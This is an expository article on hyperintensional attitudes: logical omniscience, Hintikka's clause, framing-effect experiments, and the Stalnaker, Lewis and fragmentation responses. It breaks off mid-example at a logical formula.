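# Hyperintensional intention and ignorance: how an agent can take different attitudes to necessarily equivalent propositions

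## Possible worlds, necessary equivalence and the substitution test

An attitude is hyperintensional when a person can take it towards one proposition but not another, even though the two are true in exactly the same possible situations. A proposition here is what a sentence expresses, and also what a person believes, knows, intends or is ignorant of. Knowledge and belief are the standard examples of hyperintensional attitudes. More recently, *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) treats ignorance as hyperintensional, and *Hyperintensional Intention* (Khaitovich and Özgün, 2025) treats intention the same way.

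Take a triangle drawn on a blackboard, and two sentences about it:

(1) The triangle has three equal sides.

(2) The triangle has three equal angles.

In ordinary plane geometry a triangle cannot satisfy one of these and fail the other. Yet a pupil who has just measured the sides, but has not met the theorem that connects sides with angles, seems to know (1) without knowing (2). This is puzzling because it is natural to think that learning something means ruling out ways things might have been. After measuring, the pupil can rule out every situation in which the sides are unequal, and those are exactly the situations in which the angles are unequal. So the pupil has already ruled out everything that (2) rules out, and it is hard to say what is left to learn. The pupil has surely failed to notice the connection, but a theory of knowledge then has to explain what the pupil has failed to notice.

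People can react differently to two sentences even when the sentences are obviously equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) gives the example of a job applicant who is told either that they have a 40% chance of succeeding or that they have a 60% chance of failing. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in their work on such "framing effects" that people more readily believe in a good outcome when they hear the first description. This is evidence about how people form a further belief, not a case of believing one sentence and disbelieving its equivalent, but it does suggest that the pupil's predicament is not limited to people who don't know a theorem.

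### Worlds, intensions and kinds of necessity

A possible world is a complete way things could have been. It is complete in that it settles everything, including the weather in Prague, the number of stars and the sides of every triangle. The actual world is one possible world. A proposition is necessary if it is true at all possible worlds, possible if it is true at some, and contingent if it is true at some but not all.

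The intension of a sentence is the set of possible worlds at which the sentence is true. (Some writers use a function that assigns "true" or "false" to each world, which comes to the same thing.) One sentence entails another when every world in the intension of the first is also in the intension of the second. Two sentences are necessarily equivalent when they have the same intension, so that each entails the other. Sentences (1) and (2) are necessarily equivalent, and each is contingent because somebody might have drawn a different triangle.

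One might go further and identify the proposition a sentence expresses with the sentence's intension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) describes a picture of inquiry that makes this attractive. On this picture, a person's total information is the set of worlds that the person cannot yet rule out. Someone indoors with the curtains closed cannot rule out some worlds with rain and some with sunshine, but can rule out the sunny ones after looking outside and seeing rain. If language serves to pass on information, then the content of "It is raining" is naturally the set of worlds where it rains. The view that necessarily equivalent sentences express the same proposition is called intensionalism. It implies that there is only one necessary proposition, since all necessary truths are true at every world and so have the same intension. "2 + 2 = 4" and "Equilateral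 triangles are equiangular" both express that proposition.

How much this covers depends on which truths are necessary, and there are several kinds of necessity. On the standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a proposition is logically necessary if it follows from the laws of logic, as "Either it is raining or it is not" does. Metaphysical necessity is broader and includes whatever could not have been otherwise in the most unrestricted sense, whether or not logic alone guarantees it. One can then follow the philosopher Kit Fine and define mathematical necessity as the metaphysical necessity of mathematical truths.

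The best-known examples of metaphysical necessity outside logic and mathematics come from Saul Kripke. "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" name the same man, and on Kripke's account a name picks out the same person at every world at which it picks out anyone. So there is no world at which Mark Twain exists but is not Samuel Clemens. Yet a reader who lives next door to a Mr Clemens and owns several books by Mark Twain needs evidence to discover that the author and the neighbour are the same man, whereas the pupil with the triangle could in principle work out the missing truth by reasoning alone. Similarly, Kripke holds that having atomic number 79 is essential to gold, though it took chemistry to establish this. These cases show that a truth can be necessary without being knowable by reasoning alone.

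What the laws of nature require is necessary only in a weaker sense than the one used here. Many philosophers think the laws could have been different. If they are right, two sentences can agree at every world with our laws without being necessarily equivalent.

### The substitution test

The word "hyperintensional" comes from a classification of operators, which are expressions such as "not", "necessarily" or "Anna knows that" that combine with a sentence to make a longer one. The test is whether replacing the embedded sentence with another can change the truth value of the whole.

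Suppose that John's only pets are two dogs. (The example is from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds*.) Then these are both true:

(3) All John's dogs are mammals.

(4) All John's pets are mammals.

Putting "not" in front of either of two true sentences produces a false one, because the truth value of a negation depends only on the truth value of the sentence it negates. Operators that work this way are extensional, which means that sentences with the same truth value are always interchangeable after them.

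Sentences with the same truth value cannot always be exchanged after "necessarily". Sentences (3) and (4) have the same truth value, but "Necessarily, (3)" is true because a dog could not be anything but a mammal, while "Necessarily, (4)" is false because John might have kept a canary as a pet. Sentences that are true at the same worlds can be exchanged, because whether a sentence is true at every world depends only on its intension, the set of worlds at which it is true. Logicians write "necessarily" as □ and call it an intensional operator.

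"The pupil knows that" appears to fail even this more lenient condition. The pupil knows that the triangle has three equal sides and, it seems, does not know that it has three equal angles, although (1) and (2) have the same intension. An operator that fails this condition is hyperintensional.

| Operator | Can one always exchange sentences with the same truth value? | Can one always exchange sentences with the same intension? | Class |
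|---|---|---|---|
| not | yes | yes | extensional |
| necessarily | no | yes | intensional |
| the pupil knows that | no | apparently not | hyperintensional |

A single pair of necessarily equivalent sentences on which an operator differs is enough to show that it is hyperintensional, while showing that it is not requires establishing that it does not differ on any such pair. This is one reason why so much of the literature consists of examples, and why opponents of hyperintensionality spend so much effort explaining them away.

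*Some remarks on semantics and expressiveness of the Sentential Calculus with Identity* (2021) observes that hyperintensionality seems to have no standard formal definition. Jespersen and Duží warn in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on the subject that some authors say "intensional" where others would say "hyperintensional".

M. J. Cresswell coined the term "hyperintensional" in *Hyperintensional Logic* (1975), where he defined hyperintensional contexts as those "which do not respect logical equivalence". Jespersen and Duží trace the observation to Rudolf Carnap, who pointed out in 1947 that belief sentences are neither extensional nor intensional. Most authors now use the word more broadly than Cresswell did, for contexts that do not respect necessary equivalence of any unrestricted kind, mathematical and metaphysical as well as logical.

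Logical equivalence is a special case of necessary equivalence, so whatever is hyperintensional in Cresswell's sense is also hyperintensional in the current sense. The converse does not hold. The operator "Unlimited reasoning, without any evidence, could establish that" separates "Mark Twain, if he exists, is Mark Twain" from "Mark Twain, if he exists, is Samuel Clemens". These sentences are necessarily equivalent, so the operator is hyperintensional in the current sense. But it should not separate two logically equivalent sentences, because unlimited reasoning could always derive one from the other, so it is not hyperintensional in Cresswell's sense. The strongest case for hyperintensional belief would use pairs that logic alone makes equivalent, because their equivalence does not depend on Kripke's views about names or on any philosophy of mathematics.

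### New vocabulary without new truth conditions

Necessarily equivalent sentences are easy to construct. For any sentences A and B, A is necessarily equivalent to "A and (B or not B)".

| A | B | not B | B or not B | A and (B or not B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true |
| true | false | true | true | true |
| false | true | false | true | false |
| false | false | true | true | false |

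The fourth column is true in every row. A conjunction with one part that is always true has the truth value of the other part, so the last column repeats the first. The two sentences are therefore logically equivalent in classical logic and in many weaker systems.

The equivalence is useful because B can be about anything. Let A be "Mary is eating an ice cream" and B be "John is eating chips". Then A is equivalent to "Mary is eating an ice cream, and John is either eating chips or not". The *Hyperintensionality* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this pair, in connection with the work of Jon Barwise and John Perry, to argue that even seeing is hyperintensional. Someone can see that Mary is eating an ice cream when John is out of view, and it would be odd to say that they see anything about John and chips.

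The longer sentence is true under the same conditions as the shorter one, but it also mentions a person and a food, and another choice of B would bring in quarks or the Peace of Westphalia. Each sentence A therefore has an unlimited number of logical equivalents, most of which bring in subjects unrelated to A. If an attitude obeys the principle of closure under equivalence, anyone who has it to A also has it to all of these equivalents, including those that contain concepts the person lacks. This differs from the pupil's case, because the pupil understands (2) but has not seen that it is true, whereas a person without the concept of a quark cannot even ask whether a sentence about quarks is true.

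### Hintikka's clause

The standard logical theory of knowledge and belief, which goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), accepts closure under equivalence because of how it treats attitudes. Hintikka's basic assumption is that ascribing an attitude to someone divides the possible worlds into those in accordance with the attitude and those incompatible with it. *Notes to Epistemic Logic* (Rendsvig, Symons and Wang 2023) quotes this assumption. Hintikka held to it for decades, and in 2007 he called the corresponding observation about knowledge "all we need for most of epistemic logic".

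The formal version uses a relation of accessibility between worlds. A world is accessible from w, for a given person, if it is compatible with everything the person knows at w. Writing K for "the person knows that", the clause is:

KA is true at w if and only if A is true at every world accessible from w.

Belief, written B, has a clause of the same form with its own accessibility relation. The actual world is always compatible with what a person knows, since only truths can be known, but it may be incompatible with what the person believes.

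A small model shows the clause at work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) describes a woman called Zoe who can hear her yard but not see it. A hen in the yard would always cluck. A dog would never bark. Three worlds are enough:

| World | Hen in the yard? | Dog in the yard? | Worlds accessible from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | yes | w1, w2 |
| w2 (actual) | yes | no | w1, w2 |
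| w3 | no | no | w3 |

At w2 Zoe hears clucking, which excludes w3, but she cannot tell w1 from w2 by what she hears. She therefore knows "There is a hen", which is true at both accessible worlds, but not "There is no dog", which is false at w1. Both sentences are true at w2, so replacing a sentence under K with another of the same truth value can turn a true statement into a false one, as it can under "necessarily".

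The sentence "There is a hen, and there is either a dog or no dog" is true at w1 and w2, so Zoe knows it under Hintikka's clause. She would know it even if she had never heard of dogs, because the clause does not depend on which concepts she has. In general, if A and B are true at the same worlds, they are true at the same accessible worlds, so KA and KB must have the same truth value. The clause therefore makes knowledge and belief intensional, not hyperintensional. By the same reasoning, an agent who knows or believes a proposition also knows or believes everything it entails, which is the source of the problem of logical omniscience.

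### Operators and contents

In the cases of the pupil, the neighbour of Mr Clemens and the person who sees only Mary, a sentence of the form "She knows that A" seems true and the corresponding sentence with a necessarily equivalent B seems false. This is evidence about operators, and to conclude that A and B express different propositions we also need the premise that the truth value of "She knows that A" depends only on which proposition A expresses. Given that premise, the two reports can differ in truth value only if the propositions differ, and propositions must then be finer than sets of worlds.

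Cresswell's "paradox of hyperintensional contexts" arises from three assumptions that cannot all be true: a person can believe one of two logically equivalent propositions without believing the other, propositions are sets of possible worlds, and "x believes that" is a genuine operator on propositions. Hintikka's followers can keep the last two and reject the first. Another response is to deny that propositions are sets of worlds, although each may still determine such a set. A third is to give up the assumption about "believes that" and say, for instance, that belief reports relate a person to a sentence. "The triangle has three equal sides" and "The triangle has three equal angles" are different sentences, so the belief reports can differ in truth value even if both sentences express the same proposition, understood as a set of worlds. Someone who gives this third response accepts a hyperintensional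 operator but rejects hyperintensional contents.

The reverse combination is also coherent. A theory can distinguish the proposition that 2 + 2 = 4 from the proposition that equilateral triangles are equiangular, because only the second is about triangles, and still apply Hintikka's clause to knowledge. The clause depends only on the worlds where a proposition is true, so anyone who knew one of the two would know the other. Distinguishing propositions more finely therefore allows for the pupil's ignorance only if the account of knowledge uses those distinctions.

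## Knowing one truth and missing its equivalent

Zoe can hear the hen in her yard but cannot see the yard. According to Hintikka's clause, she knows whatever is true at every world compatible with what she hears. The truths of logic and mathematics hold at every world, so by the same clause she knows all of them too.

### Three forms of logical omniscience

Logical omniscience is the unwanted result that agents know or believe every logical truth and every consequence of what they know or believe. Its three forms all follow from Hintikka's clause.

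The clause implies that knowledge is closed under entailment. Suppose that Zoe knows A and that A entails B. By the clause, A is true at every world accessible to her. Since A entails B, B is also true at all of those worlds. So, by the clause again, Zoe knows B.

We can derive even more quickly that Zoe knows every logical truth. A logical truth is true at every world, so it is true at every accessible world, and Zoe knows it whatever her evidence. If mathematical truths also hold at every world, she knows all of those too.

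Closure under equivalence is a special case of closure under entailment. If A and B are equivalent, then A entails B, so closure under entailment implies that anyone who knows A also knows B. These derivations don't depend on anything specific to knowledge, so they also work for belief.

The converse does not hold, because an attitude can be closed under equivalence without being closed under entailment. Neighbourhood semantics, which goes back to Dana Scott and Richard Montague, provides an example. A neighbourhood model gives each person a list of sets of worlds instead of a set of accessible worlds. The person believes A if and only if the set of worlds where A is true is on the list. A model might have three worlds, one with a hen and a dog in the yard, one with only a hen, and one with neither. If the only set on Zoe's list is the one that contains just the world with both animals, she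 believes "There is a hen and a dog" but not "There is a hen", because the second sentence is true at two worlds and no set of two worlds is on her list. She also believes no logical truth, since the set of all three worlds is not on her list.

This repair removes closure under entailment and automatic belief in logical truths. But it keeps closure under equivalence, as Berto and Özgün (2023) point out in *The Logic of Framing Effects*. Equivalent sentences are true at the same set of worlds, and that set is either on the list or not. So if Zoe believes one necessary truth, such as 2 + 2 = 4, she believes all of them.

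The repair works only if people can believe a conjunction without believing its parts, for example that John is tall and handsome without believing that he is tall. If A entails B, then A is equivalent to "A and B", because adding B rules out no further worlds. By closure under equivalence, someone who believes A believes "A and B". If they also believe the parts of that conjunction, they believe B, which restores closure under entailment. Berto and Özgün quote Timothy Williamson's view that knowing a conjunction may constitute knowing its parts, much as a proof of a conjunction counts as a proof of each part. Anyone who agrees and wants to avoid the rest of logical omniscience has to give up closure under equivalence.

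### The argument for hyperintensional belief

The argument that belief is hyperintensional has two premises:

(P1) Somebody believes A and does not believe B.

(P2) A and B are true at exactly the same possible worlds.

"Believes that" is hyperintensional if both premises hold for even one person and one pair of sentences. As before, we need the further premise that belief is a relation to propositions to conclude that A and B express different propositions.

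A child who has just learned to add seems to believe that 2 + 2 = 4 and to have no view about Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2.

One argument for P1 comes from what people learn from proofs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the view that information rules out possible worlds to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap. On this view, nobody could learn anything from Fermat's Last Theorem, because it is true at every world and so rules none out. Yet the proof was major news to mathematicians, and it ran to over 130 pages, as *Hyperintensionality and overfitting* (Berto 2024) notes. It is hard to see what the proof was for if everyone who knew that 2 + 2 = 4 already knew the theorem.

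Anyone who doubts that mathematical truths hold at every possible world can challenge P2 in this example. That challenge does not apply if both sentences are logical truths. Let A be "Either it is raining or it is not", and let B be a valid formula with twenty different sentence letters. A truth table for B would have 2²⁰ rows, more than a million. Someone might understand every letter and connective in B and still have no idea whether it is valid. Logic alone makes A and B true at every world, so the only way to resist the argument here is to reject P1.

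Several philosophers resist it. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis tried to account for such cases using possible worlds alone. According to Berto, Williamson suspects that the judgements behind P1 come from a fallible rule of thumb for ascribing beliefs.

### Three reasons for missing an equivalent

People miss equivalents for different reasons, though the examples in the literature look alike because each describes a person who accepts only one of two equivalent sentences.

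Sometimes a person misses the equivalent truth because the reasoning is too hard, as with Fermat's Last Theorem, the twenty-letter formula and the pupil with the triangle. The person understands the sentence and needs no further evidence about the world. With enough time, memory and ingenuity, they could use what they already know to work out the truth they are missing.

In other cases the person knows one thing under two names. "Hesperus" was a Greek name for the evening star and "Phosphorus" for the morning star, and both are the planet Venus. As with Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens, the identity is necessary on Kripke's account, but an observer who has seen the planet at dusk and at dawn can't discover it by reasoning alone and needs to track the planet across the sky. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example with common nouns. "Woodchuck" and "whistle-pig" name the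 same animal, so "All woodchucks are woodchucks" and "All woodchucks are whistle-pigs" are necessarily equivalent. The first is trivial, but one might learn the second from a zoologist.

Finally, the person may lack a concept. Berto and Özgün adapt an example of Stalnaker's about William III, king of England at the end of the seventeenth century. William believed that England could avoid war. This entails that England could avoid nuclear war, but William had no concept of nuclear weapons and so had no belief about avoiding nuclear war. This is a counterexample to closure under entailment, and the same trick as before turns it into a counterexample to closure under equivalence. "England can avoid war" is equivalent to "England can avoid war and can avoid nuclear war", but William could not have believed the longer sentence.

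### Ideal agents and commitments

A defender of Hintikka can reply that the clause was not meant to describe what people actually have in mind. KA could instead mean "A follows from what the agent knows" or "What the agent knows commits the agent to A". Or the clause could describe an ideal agent with unlimited reasoning ability, much as some economic models describe perfectly consistent consumers.

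This works well when the reasoning is too hard. The pupil's measurements and the axioms of geometry imply that the angles are equal, so the pupil is in a good sense committed to that conclusion, and an ideal reasoner in the pupil's place would know it.

If the accessible worlds are all possible in Kripke's sense, Hintikka's clause is wrong even about ideal reasoners when one thing has two names. An ideal reasoner who had seen Venus at dusk and at dawn, and had no other evidence, would not know that Hesperus is Phosphorus. Under the clause, the reasoner does know it, because there is no possible world where the planet exists and the sentence is false.

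The case of William III is less clear. What he believed could not have been true unless England could avoid nuclear war, so one might say he was committed to that. But better reasoning would not have given him the concept of a nuclear weapon. One could stipulate that ideal agents have every concept, including those nobody has thought of yet, though it is doubtful how much we could learn from such an agent about what William believed.

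The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out a more general problem with the reply. Even if the clause is a good theory of commitment, we still have no logical theory of knowledge and belief themselves. It may not be a good theory of commitment either. Suppose someone has inconsistent beliefs, as confused people often do. No possible world is compatible with all those beliefs, so no world is accessible. Every sentence is then trivially true at all accessible worlds, and the person is committed to everything, including that Mars is made of marbles. Requiring at least one accessible world avoids this, but it amounts to denying that anyone has inconsistent beliefs. It is also unclear why a finite person should be rationally committed to infinitely many complicated consequences that interest no one.

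Most logicians accept the law "If not-not-A, then A", but some do not accept every instance of it and have arguments against it. If the law is valid, the clause counts them as knowing it. A lack of skill or time can hardly explain their failure to believe it, since they have thought about it for longer than most people who accept it.

Some attitudes are not closed under entailment even if we idealise the agent as a perfect reasoner. Berto and Özgün mention desire. A perfect reasoner can want a headache to go away without wanting to have a headache, even though a headache cannot go away unless one has it.

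### Framing experiments

Most of the cases so far are thought experiments, but psychologists have collected data on framing effects like the one about the job applicant's chances.

*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) gives the figures from a 1982 study by McNeil and colleagues, who asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. In the survival version, 90 of every 100 surgery patients live through the post-operative period and 34 are alive after five years, compared with 100 and 22 for radiation. In the mortality version, 10 of every 100 surgery patients die during that period and 66 die within five years, compared with none and 78 for radiation. Subtracting the numbers in one version from 100 gives those in the other. Yet Berto and Özgün report that physicians tend to believe patients should have an operation with a 90% one-month survival rate, and tend not to believe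 this of an operation with 10% mortality in the first month.

The most famous experiment of this kind is Tversky and Kahneman's (1981) disease problem, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One group read how many people each programme would save, and the other read how many would die.

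| Group | Certain option | Risky option | Chose the certain option | Chose the risky option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 students | 200 saved | 1/3 probability that all 600 are saved, 2/3 that none are | 72% | 28% |
| 155 students | 400 die | 1/3 probability that nobody dies, 2/3 that all 600 die | 22% | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 are saved, the other 400 die, and the two risky options are likewise equivalent. Tversky and Kahneman call the two problems "effectively identical" and observed the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

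The experiment is more direct evidence for hyperintensional preference than for hyperintensional belief. Each student saw only one version, so the experiment does not show that any individual accepted one description while rejecting the other. The students were also making choices, not reporting beliefs. According to Tversky and Kahneman, the wording changes the point from which people measure outcomes. People then see lives saved as gains and deaths as losses, and they tend to avoid risks when they see gains and take risks when they see losses. If this is right, both groups may have had the same beliefs about how many people would live, and only their preferences depended on the description.

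The effect is well established, though smaller than it first appeared. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, put the disease problem to 6,271 people in 36 samples. They found an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original study, and the effect was statistically significant in 86% of the samples. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, collected answers from 88,181 people in 47 countries during the first months of the pandemic. The effect was larger than under normal circumstances and varied substantially between countries. However, Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, asked 1,000 Americans about a version that concerned COVID-19 itself and found a difference of only about five percentage points, which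 was not significant. Most of the other pandemic replications he reviews did find the effect.

### Are the two descriptions equivalent?

The disease problem is evidence of hyperintensionality only if the two versions are equivalent, and some psychologists doubt that they are. "200 people will be saved" does not specify what happens to the other 400. The psychologist David Mandel proposed that people read it as "at least 200 people will be saved", and read "400 people will die" as "at least 400 people will die". On that reading, the certain option is better in the first version than in the second, and choosing it makes sense only in the first.

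Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% chose the certain option when it was about lives saved and 26% when it was about deaths. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. The smaller gap seems to support his proposal, but the reduction was not statistically significant, and he had only about 38 people in each condition. In *Exactly* (2013), Simmons and Nelson repeated the experiment with about 98 people in each condition and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly".

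Another approach is to state in full what happens to everyone. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, varied whether each option mentioned the good outcome, the bad outcome or both. The framing effect grew, disappeared or reversed depending on which descriptions they compared, so part of the original result comes from what the descriptions leave out. In most earlier studies, the effect disappeared when both options were fully described. DeKay and Dou found that it remained, but only 97 of their participants saw complete descriptions.

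DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, reran the experiment with 1,697 American adults. For one group, the complete description of the certain option was, in effect, "200 are saved and 400 are not saved"; for the other, it was "200 do not die and 400 die." FORRT's atlas of replication studies lists the replication as successful and quotes DeKay's summary that all the earlier effects appeared again, this time with 477 people choosing between complete descriptions.

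This makes it difficult to attribute the whole effect to missing information about the outcomes. But as Rachev and colleagues note, people may draw conclusions from what a description leaves unsaid. If a doctor chooses to talk about deaths, for instance, a patient might reasonably take this as a warning. The patient would then have learned more from the doctor's choice of words than the words mean, and a theory that treats beliefs as purely intensional could allow for that.

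### The logic of framing effects

Berto and Özgün take framing at face value, as a case where people believe one of two equivalent propositions and not the other. They suggest that someone who thinks about survival may not be thinking about death at the time. This differs from not knowing that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, because subtracting 10 from 100 is easy. It also differs from not knowing that Hesperus is Phosphorus, because no observation is needed to get from 90% survival to 10% mortality. Nor do physicians lack the concept of mortality.

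One logic of belief combines two ideas. The first is that belief is sensitive to a sentence's topic, which is what the sentence is about, as distinct from when it is true. The second is psychologists' distinction between long-term memory, which stores most of what a person believes, and working memory, which holds the little they are using at the moment. Beliefs in working memory are called active, and those in long-term memory passive.

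In the formal model, a person has finitely many memory cells. Each consists of a set of worlds, which represents information, and a topic. At any time one cell is active. Write g for the whole topic that the person grasps, which combines the topics of all the cells. Then:

- The person actively believes A if and only if A is true at every world in the active cell, and the topic of A is part of that cell's topic.
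- The person passively believes A if and only if A is true at every world that belongs to all the cells, and the topic of A is part of g.

Suppose a physician has two cells with the same information, which rules out every world where the one-month survival rate is not 90%. The topic of one cell is survival and the topic of the other is mortality. While the survival cell is active, the physician actively believes that 90% survive but not that 10% die. "10% die" is true at all the same worlds, but its topic is not part of the active cell's topic. The physician still believes it passively, because mortality is part of g.

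Closure under equivalence therefore fails for active belief, even if the person grasps both topics and passively believes that the two sentences are equivalent. Gaines repeats a story of Kahneman's that fits this. Tversky put the disease problem to public-health officials, who also gave inconsistent answers. When he confronted them with the inconsistency, they responded with "embarrassed silence". They seem to have recognised the equivalence as soon as it came up.

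Some closure principles still hold. A person believes a conjunction if and only if they believe both conjuncts. More generally, if A entails B, a person who believes A also believes B, provided that B's topic is part of the relevant topic (the active cell's topic for active belief, and g for passive belief).

This makes the logic less fine-grained than one that distinguishes beliefs by the sentences that express them. *Constructive Decision Theory* takes the sentence-based approach. It treats options as pieces of language, and a decision-maker can treat "k patients live" and "100 − k patients die" differently. Berto and Özgün think distinguishing every sentence goes too far, because "John is tall and handsome" and "John is handsome and tall" have the same content. They accept that a sentence-based account may be better for effects of order, such as when a shopper buys the first acceptable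 item in a list of search results.

The logic describes which beliefs are active, but explaining why thinking about mortality should put physicians off surgery also requires a theory of how people evaluate outcomes. The logic also brings back a limited form of logical omniscience. If a person's memory cells contradict each other, no world belongs to all of them, and the person passively believes every sentence whose topic is part of g. Since Fermat's Last Theorem is true at every world, anyone actively thinking about its topic believes it. The logic allows for people who have never thought about Fermat's equation, but not for the mathematicians who thought about it for years without knowing whether the theorem was true.

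## Explaining the cases with possible worlds alone

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis knew that people are not logically omniscient, but they still took propositions to be sets of possible worlds. Stalnaker did so because of his view of belief, on which to believe A is to be in a state that, under good conditions, one is in only if A is true. If A entails B, then under those conditions one is in that state only if B is true, so the state also counts as a belief that B. *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Tang 2023) points out that closure under entailment then follows from what belief is, and is not just a side effect of Hintikka's clause. A philosopher who accepts this has to explain the apparent counterexamples without distinguishing more propositions.

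### Ignorance of what a sentence expresses

Stalnaker's book *Inquiry* (1984) proposes that people who seem ignorant of a necessary truth instead don't know which proposition a sentence expresses. This works very well for some examples. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, imagines walking around in a T-shirt, confident that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, and saying "I don't know if it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit". The two temperatures are the same, so the speaker already knows that it is that warm, but doesn't know which temperature "50 degrees Fahrenheit" refers to. That is a contingent fact, since people could have defined the scale differently.

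Stalnaker treats mathematics in the same way. Soysal, in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, has the example of Ola, who doesn't seem to know that 5,801 is prime. It is prime, so if propositions are sets of worlds, "5,801 is prime" expresses the set of all worlds, and Ola believes that proposition, as everyone does. But consider this one:

(5) The sentence "5,801 is prime" expresses the set of all worlds.

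(5) is contingent. In a community that wrote numbers in base nine, "5,801" would stand for the number we write as 4,294, which is even, and the sentence would be false. Ola can therefore fail to know (5) even under Hintikka's clause. Each mathematical sentence also has its own proposition like (5) that someone can fail to know.

This account also requires a theory of belief reports. "Ola believes that 5,801 is prime" can't simply mean that she believes the proposition expressed by "5,801 is prime", because then the report would be true. Stalnaker holds that such a report is usually about the sentence, and that context determines when to read it that way.

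But Ola presumably knows that we count in tens, so the community that counts in nines doesn't represent anything she is unsure about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with the example of a mathematician who wonders whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even whole number larger than two is the sum of two primes, is true. The mathematician learned at school what "even", "sum" and "prime" mean and understands how English grammar combines them, so the doubt seems to be about numbers rather than English.

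Defenders can reply that someone may understand every word of a sentence without knowing which set of worlds it expresses. The sentence has a complicated structure and the set has none, so identifying the set from the sentence can take a lot of work. Soysal finds support for this in Rudolf Carnap's view that to understand mathematical language is to know its axioms, and that mathematicians try to find out which sentences follow from them. On this view, the mathematician can be a competent speaker who has not yet worked out what the conjecture expresses.

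This makes the objection less damaging but raises another. If what the sentence expresses follows from things the mathematician knows, then by closure under entailment the mathematician already knows it. Speaks (2007) gives a short version of this argument in *Stalnaker's theory of belief ascriptions*. Let F be a sentence that states Fermat's Last Theorem, and suppose that someone believes that F means that no whole numbers satisfy Fermat's equation for powers above two. Since necessarily no whole numbers do, this belief entails that F is true. By closure, the person believes that F is true, which they were supposed not to believe.

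Soysal reports that Jason Stanley and Stalnaker reply by denying that ordinary speakers believe the claim about what F means. Speakers may only believe that a sentence of the form "F means that..." is true. Someone can believe this without believing the claim itself, because a person who has no idea what a dodecahedron is can still tell that "'Dodecahedra have twelve faces' means that dodecahedra have twelve faces" is true.

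Stalnaker raised a version of the problem that this reply doesn't touch. Bjerring and Tang illustrate it with a football match. Suppose someone knows these three things:

- "It rains" is true.
- "If it rains, then AC Milan's game will be cancelled" is true.
- Whenever "A" and "If A, then B" are both true, "B" is true.

All three are contingent facts about sentences. But in every possible world where they all hold, "AC Milan's game will be cancelled" is also true, so by closure the person knows that this sentence is true. That seems harmless here, but by the same reasoning, a student who knows that the axioms of a logical system are true, and that its rules lead from truths to truths, would know of each theorem that it is true, including those that nobody has proved. Stalnaker accepted that the argument was valid, but wrote of such knowledge that "of course I know no such thing."

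Other failures don't seem to involve words. Schwarz describes a chess player who makes a move that allows checkmate in two. A friend could explain that the opponent will move the bishop, that there are only two possible replies, and that each leads to mate. The player would agree with every step and learn no new fact. It would be odd to say this player was unsure what a sentence meant. Schwarz says the player had all the information but hadn't put it together.

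### Minds in fragments

In 1982, Lewis had proposed a way to make sense of this. He said he used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. No possible world fits all three beliefs, so under Hintikka's clause Lewis would have believed everything. His solution was to divide the mind into fragments, with different fragments guiding behaviour in different situations. Each fragment is a non-empty set of possible worlds, so it is consistent and closed under entailment. A person believes A if and only if A is true at every world in at least one fragment.

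Stalnaker used the same idea to answer the problem about axioms. If one fragment contains the information that it is raining and another that rain will cancel the match, the person may believe both without believing that the match is off. On this view, reasoning consists in bringing fragments together.

Fragmentation works less well when there is only one premise. Suppose a person believes A, and B follows from A by a long and difficult proof. The fragment that contains A is closed under entailment, so it also contains B, and the person believes B. Adding more fragments makes no difference. For the same reason, a person who believes A believes everything equivalent to A, and every necessary truth. Fragmentation alone therefore blocks only inferences from premises that the person keeps in separate fragments. Mark Jago objects that it is often easy to join three premises into one long conjunction,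 but hard to see what follows from it.

This is why the defenders of fragmentation combine it with Stalnaker's account of mathematical ignorance. Elga and Rayo (2021) give the most detailed theory of this kind in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*. They start from a crossword clue with four blanks followed by the letters M and T. Two people know the word "dreamt" and can spell it, but only one solves the clue. The other could use the information when writing an essay, or when asked whether "dreamt" ends in "mt", but can't recall it when looking at the blanks. Elga and Rayo represent a person by a table that assigns a probability function to each kind of situation in which the person might have to choose. Each function is defined on sets of possible worlds and obeys the ordinary laws of probability.

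Using several functions helps with a problem about obvious steps. We expect a competent person to be at least as confident that it is sunny as that it is sunny and windy. More generally, confidence should not fall when the step from one sentence to the next is obvious. But long proofs consist of obvious steps, so a single function that respects every obvious step must assign at least as much confidence to the end of a proof as to the beginning. With several functions, each obvious step can hold in some situation even if no single situation has them all.

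Elga and Rayo apply this to a single difficult sentence. Professor Moriarty offers Dr Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W)).

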